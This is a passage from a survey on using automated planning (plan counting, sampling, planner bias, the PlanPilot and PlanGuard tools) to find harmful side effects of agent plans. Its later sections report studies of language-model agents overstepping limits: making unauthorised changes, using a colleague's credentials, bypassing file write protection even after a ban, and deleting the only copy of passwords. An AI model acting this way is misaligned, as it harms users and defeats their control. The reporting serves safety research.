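The researchers tested Planalyst on the hardest of these jobs, counting all the plans. They used 1,094 IPC tasks in which every action has the same cost, and allowed 30 minutes and 6 GiB of memory per task. For each task, they took the shortest plan length they could find in an online collection and in runs of recent competition winners, then raised the limit on plan length in steps to 1.5 times that length. K\* and SymK, which list plans in order of increasing cost, had to generate every plan within the limit to count them, but didn't have to write the plans to disk.

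| Length limit | Tasks counted by K\* | By SymK | By Planalyst | Median number of plans | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 × reference | 351 | 309 | 335 | over $10^2$ | over $10^{15}$ |
| 1.1 × | 289 | 231 | 300 | over $10^4$ | over $10^{15}$ |
| 1.2 × | 212 | 173 | 251 | over $10^5$ | over $10^{15}$ |
| 1.3 × | 177 | 135 | 210 | over $10^5$ | over $10^{18}$ |
| 1.4 × | 142 | 112 | 189 | over $10^6$ | over $10^{21}$ |
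| 1.5 × | 112 | 91 | 170 | over $10^6$ | over $10^{21}$ |

K\* did best at the reference length, where many tasks have only a few hundred plans, but Planalyst led from 1.1 times that length onwards. In a domain about circuits, Planalyst counted $8.9 \times 10^{12}$ plans for one task, while K\* reached at most about 10 million. In a domain about preparing to watch a film, Planalyst counted the plans for all 30 tasks at both the lowest and the highest limit. K\* did so for two tasks at the lowest limit and none at the highest.

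Planalyst did badly on some other tasks. At the reference length, it counted the plans for 5 of the 40 tasks about a tidying robot, while K\* counted them for 20. The researchers attribute results like this partly to their encoding, which grows large for some tasks, and partly to the program that generates the ground actions.

No method came close to covering all the benchmark tasks. At the highest limit, Planalyst failed on 924 of the 1,094. The plan counts come from tasks that at least one program could finish, so the tasks that none could finish may well have more plans. However, these are failures to count plans, and the paper has no separate results for the yes-or-no questions, which a solver might answer on many tasks that are too large to compile.

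A million plans is already too many for a person to read. At one plan a minute for eight hours a day, reading them all would take more than five and a half years without a day off. A computer that generated a billion plans a second would take about 32,000 years to list $10^{21}$ plans.

These totals overstate the number of different outcomes because they include every reordering and every padded plan. $10^{21}$ plans may lead to a modest number of outcomes. Planalyst can't merge equivalent plans as an unordered top-quality planner does, because its formula has a separate solution for each sequence.

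### When someone can name the harm

If somebody has thought of the vase, one query determines whether any plan within the length limit breaks it. As in the insider-threat study, the solver either produces such a plan or proves that none exists. Enumerating plans is therefore worth the computation only for finding harms that nobody has named.

It also helps to know whether every plan causes the harm. If only some plans break the vase, the person can forbid breaking it and the robot can still do its job. If every plan within the step limit breaks it, forbidding that leaves no plan, and the person has to allow more steps or give up the errand. With a limit of two steps, every plan for the vase task breaks the vase.

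The answers hold only in the model and only for plans within the length limit, so a query about plans of up to ten steps can't reveal damage that takes eleven.

In one realistic case, Airbus moves aircraft parts between its sites in large cargo planes called Belugas. The parts travel on frames called jigs, which are stored in factory racks that workers can reach only from the two ends. To get to a jig in the middle, workers may have to take another one out and put it back. Engineers call this a swap and want to avoid it. They also like to keep one rack empty in case the flight schedule changes. Gnad, Hecher and colleagues (2025) write in *Interactive Exploration of Plan Spaces* that fully representing such wishes in the planning model isn't feasible, so people have to question a finished plan and refine it.

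Their tool, PlanPilot, treats these wishes as queries. Full jigs always end up in the hangars, on the far side of the racks from where the cargo planes unload. If a plan takes a full jig out of a rack on the unloading side, or an empty jig out on the hangar side, it must be making a swap. Because a single action reveals each swap, the user can forbid these actions one by one. If one of them becomes unavoidable, every remaining plan within the limit contains a swap. The user can check whether a particular rack can stay empty in the same way, by forbidding every action that loads it.

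Gnad and colleagues tested the tools on 31 Beluga tasks for which they had an optimal plan, with 30 minutes and 3.5 GB per task. K\* could list all the optimal plans for two tasks, and SymK for none. Counting the plans worked on more tasks, and PlanPilot could list the facets for even more. Its facets are tied to steps, so "load jig 3 at step 5" and "load jig 3 at step 6" are separate choices, but there were still far fewer facets than plans. When the researchers fixed 30% of the steps in advance, as a user might after making some decisions, PlanPilot could handle many more tasks.

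*PlanPilot* (Gnad, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example session that shows how quickly such choices reduce the number of plans. The task is to stack four blocks, which takes at least six steps. With a limit of 12 steps, there are 18,697 plans and 360 facets. If the robot has to pick up block A first, 1,469 plans remain. If it also has to put down block C at the seventh step, 25 remain, which is few enough to read.

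### After a query finds a harmful plan

Someone who finds one harmful plan usually wants a guarantee about all the others. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) define the smallest change to a task that makes a stated property true of at least one plan, or of every plan. They write the property in temporal logic, so it can cover the whole course of a plan. In their example, a delivery truck should return to the depot after its last delivery. Adding "truck at depot" to the goal makes this true of every plan.

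They prove that finding such a change is often about as hard as finding a plan. This gives some hope for practical tools, though the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments with a working system.

The definitions also work for the vase. If the property is "never broken", adding "not broken" to the goal is a single change that removes P1 and keeps the other three plans. Making "standing" false in the initial state is another single change that works. The robot then can't hit the vase, because that action requires the vase to be standing, and only P3 remains. This repair is sensible if somebody takes the vase out of the hall, but otherwise the model just omits a vase that is still there. The definitions let the user say which kinds of change count, and for safety the user should allow only changes that somebody will carry out.

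Gigante and colleagues also leave out plans that return to an earlier state. So a guarantee about "every plan", like a loopless list, doesn't cover plans in which a robot rolls into a nursery and back out.

Planning researchers are still working on such repairs. The programme of ICAPS (2026), a conference on automated planning, includes a paper by Huanghua Sheng and Pascal Bercher on the complexity of fixing a model when people use temporal logic to specify which solutions they want or don't want.

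### When nobody has named it

The compiled formula can help even here, because it can be used to list the actions and fluents that occur in at least one plan. Someone who forgot the vase could find "broken" in that list. FBI would need a separate search for each fluent to produce the same list. The researchers don't report using Planalyst this way, but the queries they define make it possible.

A list of single facts still won't expose harm that comes from a combination, such as bleach and ammonia. Queries about pairs could, but a model with 300 fluents has 44,850 pairs, and somebody would have to recognise the dangerous one. Harm that the model leaves out won't appear on any such list. In both cases, a person has to look at whole plans.

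People seem to find it hard to ask the right question unprompted. In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, people without training often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so the researchers had the system suggest some. PlanPilot's developers say they don't yet know how non-experts would use their tool.

*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing two ways to learn people's preferences: asking questions and showing them plans. A traveller might ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but gladly accept a lower rating for meals at less than half the price. In 88 travel tasks, a language model could get ten units of feedback from a simulated user before revising the request. When the model asked questions, the revised request allowed 9.6% of the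 plans the user would accept, weighted by how strongly the user felt about them. When it showed plans that the current request ruled out, the figure was 43.6%. The share of allowed plans that were acceptable was almost the same for the two methods, at 14.7% and 14.2% respectively.

This supports the idea that concrete plans bring out preferences that questions miss, but the comparison with side effects is imperfect. The travellers' requests were too strict and excluded plans they would have liked, whereas "in C" is too loose and admits plans people would hate. The simulated user also judged every plan exactly, while a real person may look at a plan that leaves a knife within a child's reach and not notice the danger.

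### Plans drawn at random

Planalyst can use its compiled formula to draw a random sample of whole plans for people to read, in which every plan within the limit has the same chance of appearing. Top-k and diverse planners don't offer this. The program starts at the top of the formula. At each "or", it picks a branch at random, with probability proportional to the number of plans in it, and at each "and", it follows every part.

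Such a sample can look very different from a list of the shortest plans. In the version of the vase task where the robot first switches on ten lamps in room A, a top-k list short enough to read contains only plans that break the vase, but only one in 13 of all plans with at most 13 steps breaks it. A random sample of ten plans would almost certainly include a harmless one, and a sample of 38 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that breaks the vase.

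Rare harms are another matter. If a share $p$ of the plans is unsafe, the chance that $n$ random plans all miss them is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

| Unsafe share | Chance that 1,000 plans all miss | Plans needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

The last column is roughly $3/p$. At one plan a minute, 30,000 plans take 500 hours to read. Readers also overlook some unsafe plans, and if they miss half of them, they need to read about twice as many plans. A program could check the samples much faster, but only for a harm that somebody has described to it, and a single query would check for that harm without any samples.

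The same arithmetic limits what we can conclude from a sample with no unsafe plans. If 1,000 random plans are all safe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the plans are unsafe. In a space of $10^{21}$ plans, up to about $3 \times 10^{18}$ could still be unsafe.

The unsafe share also doesn't measure how likely the robot is to do damage. In the task with ten lamps, every plan breaks the vase if the limit is 12 steps. With a limit of 13, the share falls to 1 in 13, mostly because the robot can store the vase at any of 11 points before, between or after the lamps, and each counts as a separate plan. With a limit of 14, it falls to 1 in 24. But a robot that minimises its steps will break the vase every time, whatever the limit.

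## PlanGuard and the planner-bias studies: which plans a given agent produces

Unlike Planalyst's sampler, agents don't pick plans uniformly at random. Predicting which plan an agent will pick requires knowing both the possible plans and how the agent chooses among them.

### Planner bias

Frank, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, measure how far a planner departs from a uniform choice. Let $S$ be the set of solutions to a task, which has to be finite, and let $P(s)$ be the probability that the planner returns solution $s$. A uniform choice gives each solution the probability $U(s) = 1/|S|$. The planner is biased if the distance between $P$ and $U$ is greater than zero. Three lemmas follow:

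1. A deterministic planner, which always gives the same output for the same input, is biased exactly when the task has more than one solution.
2. A planner that lists every solution and then picks one uniformly at random is unbiased.
3. A planner that makes random choices is never more biased than a deterministic one.

One suitable distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here simplifies to

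$$\sum_{s} P(s)\log_2\frac{P(s)}{U(s)} = \log_2|S| - H(P).$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the planner's choices. It is zero if the planner always returns the same plan and highest if all plans are equally likely. If all four plans for the vase task count as solutions, a planner that always returns P1 (which breaks the vase) has a bias of 2 bits. A planner that chooses P1 or P2 (which stores the vase first) with equal probability has a bias of 1 bit.

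Top-k and diverse planners can be biased too, but a top-quality planner can't be, because only one list is correct. A top-k planner can choose only among plans tied for the highest cost on its list. With $k = 2$ in the vase task, P2 and P3 tie for second place, and a deterministic planner always picks the same one. A diverse planner has more freedom, since it can return any of three pairs of plans in the vase task that share no actions. A deterministic one always returns the same pair, and if that pair is P2 and P3, rerunning the planner will never reveal the broken vase.

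Frank and colleagues suggest comparing the properties of plans, including side effects, instead of the plans themselves. A planner that always returns P2 has a bias of 2 bits over plans but only 1 bit over the vase's final state, because half of all the plans leave the vase in storage. The planner that always breaks the vase still has a bias of 2 bits. They conclude that grouping plans by their properties reduces bias, but they prove only that it reduces entropy, and elsewhere they treat lower entropy as a sign of more bias. Their conclusion does hold for the formula above, because it is a standard result that grouping outcomes can't increase this distance.

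Bias in this sense makes an agent easier to predict. A robot that breaks the vase every time is as biased as it can be, which makes it completely predictable. But it is dangerous to assume that another agent with the same goal will behave the same way.

### Five plans for the same goal

A goal recogniser is a program that infers an agent's goal from some of its actions. The standard test data contain only one sequence of actions for each goal, produced by a particular kind of planner. To study planner bias in goal recognition, Abdelwahed and colleagues used SymK to generate five plans for each goal and hid some of the actions. They tested a leading recogniser that compares the observed actions with landmarks, the facts that every plan for a goal must make true.

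In one example, an agent stacks four blocks in a particular order. The recogniser received half the actions from each of five plans for this goal and identified the goal correctly from only one.

The table shows what percentage of the goals the recogniser picked were correct. The columns differ in how many of the five plans it had to recognise to get credit for a goal.

| Actions observed | At least one plan | At least three plans | All five plans |
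|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57 | 31 | 13 |
| 30% | 78 | 61 | 35 |
| 50% | 90 | 80 | 54 |
| 70% | 95 | 90 | 77 |
| 100% | 95 | 95 | 93 |

Abdelwahed and colleagues attribute the drop to planner bias in the older data, but part of it would occur without any bias, because a recogniser with an independent 80% chance on each plan would get all five right only 33% of the time. The study also hid actions at random, so some versions may have been harder because they lost more informative actions. This recogniser works from the planning model and doesn't learn from examples, so the results don't measure how badly a recogniser trained on one planner's plans would do on another's. Still, they show that success with one plan for a goal is weak evidence of success with the others.

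### Plans from six robot planners

A direct way to find out what agents tend to do is to collect plans from several of them, as *PlanGuard* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) did for household and other physical tasks. Its tasks combine 28 settings with 12 types of hazard, and most come in pairs. The second task in each pair is risky because of a single change to the instruction or the scene.

Six planners from three families wrote plans for these tasks. The families were general models that handle images and text, similar models with extra training for robotics, and models that also control a robot's movements. Three AI judges then labelled each plan safe or unsafe by majority vote. Experts relabelled a random 1% of the training plans without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the majority on 96.0% of them.

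Five of the six planners produced the training set's 13,692 plans, which cover 3,294 tasks. Of these plans, 8,060 (59%) are unsafe. The paper's text gives this share only for all the planners together, so we can't compare the three families. Robots would probably produce a smaller share of unsafe plans in ordinary use, because the researchers put hazards into many of the tasks.

Chen and colleagues used the plans to train PlanGuard, a small model that checks a whole plan before the robot acts. It receives the plan, the instruction and an image of the scene. They tested it on 1,992 other plans, half of them unsafe, after experts had reviewed every label. The larger of its two versions classified 87.15% correctly, compared with 81.43% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the best general-purpose model they tested. Its scores imply that it missed 125 of the 996 unsafe plans and raised a false alarm on 131 of the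 996 safe ones. It did nearly as well on plans from the sixth planner, which was absent from its training, missing 35 of 250 unsafe plans compared with 30 of 250 from the planners it was trained on.

PlanGuard was weaker when the danger came from a combination of steps, such as turning on a burner and then putting napkins beside the stove. In a separate test, every step of each unsafe plan looked safe on its own. PlanGuard caught 44 of the 50 unsafe plans but also flagged 27 of the 50 safe ones.

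A detector like this could help with the reading problem by screening the output of a top-k planner. At the error rates in the main test, it would flag about 130 of every 1,000 safe plans and miss about one unsafe plan in eight. Nobody seems to have tried this, and plans from a symbolic planner might look quite different from the detector's training data.

### What several planners can miss

The PlanGuard training set has about four plans per task. They reflect what current robot planners tend to produce, including clumsy plans that would come far down a list ordered by cost. Even if all of them are safe, an unsafe plan may still exist. Searching a formal model can prove that no other plans exist within a bound, whereas running another learned planner can only add one more example.

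Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much such a collection misses. They had seven language models plan all the DESPITE tasks, each of which has a known unsafe plan. At least one model produced an unsafe plan on 65.2% of the tasks that put a person at risk, and on 74.1% of those that endangered only objects or the environment. These seem to be the closest published figures to a count of the hidden dangers that a set of plans exposes, although the plans weren't chosen for variety. The true figures may be lower, because the paper's safety score also counts plans that don't work as failures. Even so, on roughly a quarter to a third of these tasks, none of the seven models' plans revealed the known danger. The unsafe plan is typically one step shorter than the safe one, so a top-k planner would often list it early.

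An agent's actions may also differ from the plan it writes in advance. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) checked 1,800 attempts by language models against hidden planning models. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan first, but no set-up solved more than 40% when acting one step at a time. The agents usually acted without checking the current state. The study tested whether plans worked and didn't look for side effects.

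### What language-model agents do unasked

Several studies from 2026 measure side effects from agents' actions instead of their plans. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared this list with what the agent changed. The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, when the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked a question. Excluding the ambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs had an unauthorised change.

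Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 completed almost the same share of tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

The software around a model can matter even more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 500 harmless requests. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of runs with out-of-scope actions was 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing, and 27.7% in Claude Code. The prompt matters too. In a smaller set of 76 tasks, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 took out-of-scope actions in 17.1% of runs when the prompt didn't set out what it was allowed to do, and in none when it did. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the larger set, where other features of the tasks also varied.

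Even a ranking of models may not carry over from one situation to another. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut real coding sessions short and continued them with another model playing the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to bypass a file's write protection, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to make changes when the user had only asked questions. After an explicit ban on bypassing the protection, only Kimi K3 still bypassed it.

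Other studies suggest that the problem is common in programming. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the smolagents agent, running GPT-5, deleted files without being asked in 24% of file-management tasks. *SNARE* (2026), which adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, reports it on 19.51% of harmless tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes agents in real use that treat a request for an explanation as permission to change the code.

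### Would a planner have listed these harms?

In one of Qu and colleagues' scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the passwords, and in one run Claude Code deleted all five files.

Suppose a planning model has one action for deleting each file, and the goal is that both rubbish files are gone. There are 212 plans:

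| Files deleted | Plans | Plans that delete the passwords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 72 | 48 |
| 5 | 120 | 120 |

A top-k planner lists the two harmless plans first. The first plan that deletes the passwords could come anywhere from 3rd to 15th, and Claude Code's choice, deleting everything, would be among the last. The goal doesn't require the harmful deletions, so a subset top-quality planner or Polyscene would leave out every plan that deletes the passwords.

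The result depends on how the modeller defines the actions. If a single command can delete the whole folder, that command is the lowest-cost plan and comes first.

Lists of plans also leave out failed attempts, because a plan must reach the goal. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, about a quarter of the runs with unauthorised changes didn't achieve the goal, so a list of valid plans would omit them.

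### Putting the harms into a formal model

A planning model could represent many of the harms in these studies. *Task Success Is Not Enough* records the tool, action, object and affected fields for each change, which is close to a list of changed fluents. Qu and colleagues define 55 types of action, each with conditions that hold before and after it. DESPITE adds a danger counter that starts at zero, and a plan is safe only if the counter is still zero at the end. For example, putting a knife on a table increases the counter if a child is near the table.

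This evidence is partly circular because automatic checks can record only harms that someone has already defined formally. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs boundaries that someone can list before the run. Zhang and colleagues note that their method can't represent chance or continuous movement.

Software has an advantage over a house with a vase in it because the computer already keeps a record of every file. A model built from that record would include the password file even if nobody had thought of it, though the model probably wouldn't show that this was the only copy.

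A person or program still has to build the model. For DESPITE, a language model wrote tasks from sources such as hospital injury records and a database of social norms, for about one cent per accepted task. Of the 33,728 generated tasks, 46.0% failed the automatic checks, and human reviewers rejected 32.6% of the rest. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) used automatic checks and corrections to reduce about 4,000 safety scenarios to 1,400.

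Passing such checks doesn't make a model correct. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 94.4% of the formal problems GPT-4o wrote were solvable, but only 24.8% matched the description they came from. Newer methods have language models revise their work. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026), for example, uses known plans and landmarks as feedback. This helps only with effects that the feedback reveals, which may not include an unforeseen side effect. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) avoids the harder part by assuming a correct model of the actions already exists.

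The closest work to deriving a model from software is *From Capability Models to Automated Planning* (2026), which generates planning models from structured descriptions of what a system can do. No published system seems to build a planning model from an agent's working environment to search it for side effects.

### Possible plans and likely plans

Studying possible plans is useful because agents change. A reviewer who had watched Sonnet 4.6 only in OpenHands would have had little warning of what it did in Claude Code. A list of possible plans doesn't depend on the model, the surrounding software or the prompt, so it stays valid as long as the environment and the available actions stay the same. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss when watching an agent, just as rare unsafe plans are easy to miss in a random sample.

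The reason to study likely plans is that reviewers have little time. With ten more files in the folder, an agent could remove the rubbish by deleting any of 8,192 sets of files, up from 8. Most of those sets would never occur to anyone, but a few runs of a careless agent could show that the passwords were at risk. Asking a person to approve each step has drawbacks too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, instructions to seek confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

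For a single job with a fixed agent and prompt, the likely plans deserve most of the reviewer's time. Possible plans matter more when people will reuse the same goal or environment with other agents. Studying likely plans first and possible plans second also works well. A few runs might reveal that an agent deletes the password file, and a planner can then search for every other way to cause the same harm. Write-protecting the file blocks the obvious way, but Lim and Neo found agents that removed such protection or wrote to the file in another way. A planner would find those methods if its model included the actions, even if the agent under review had never used them.
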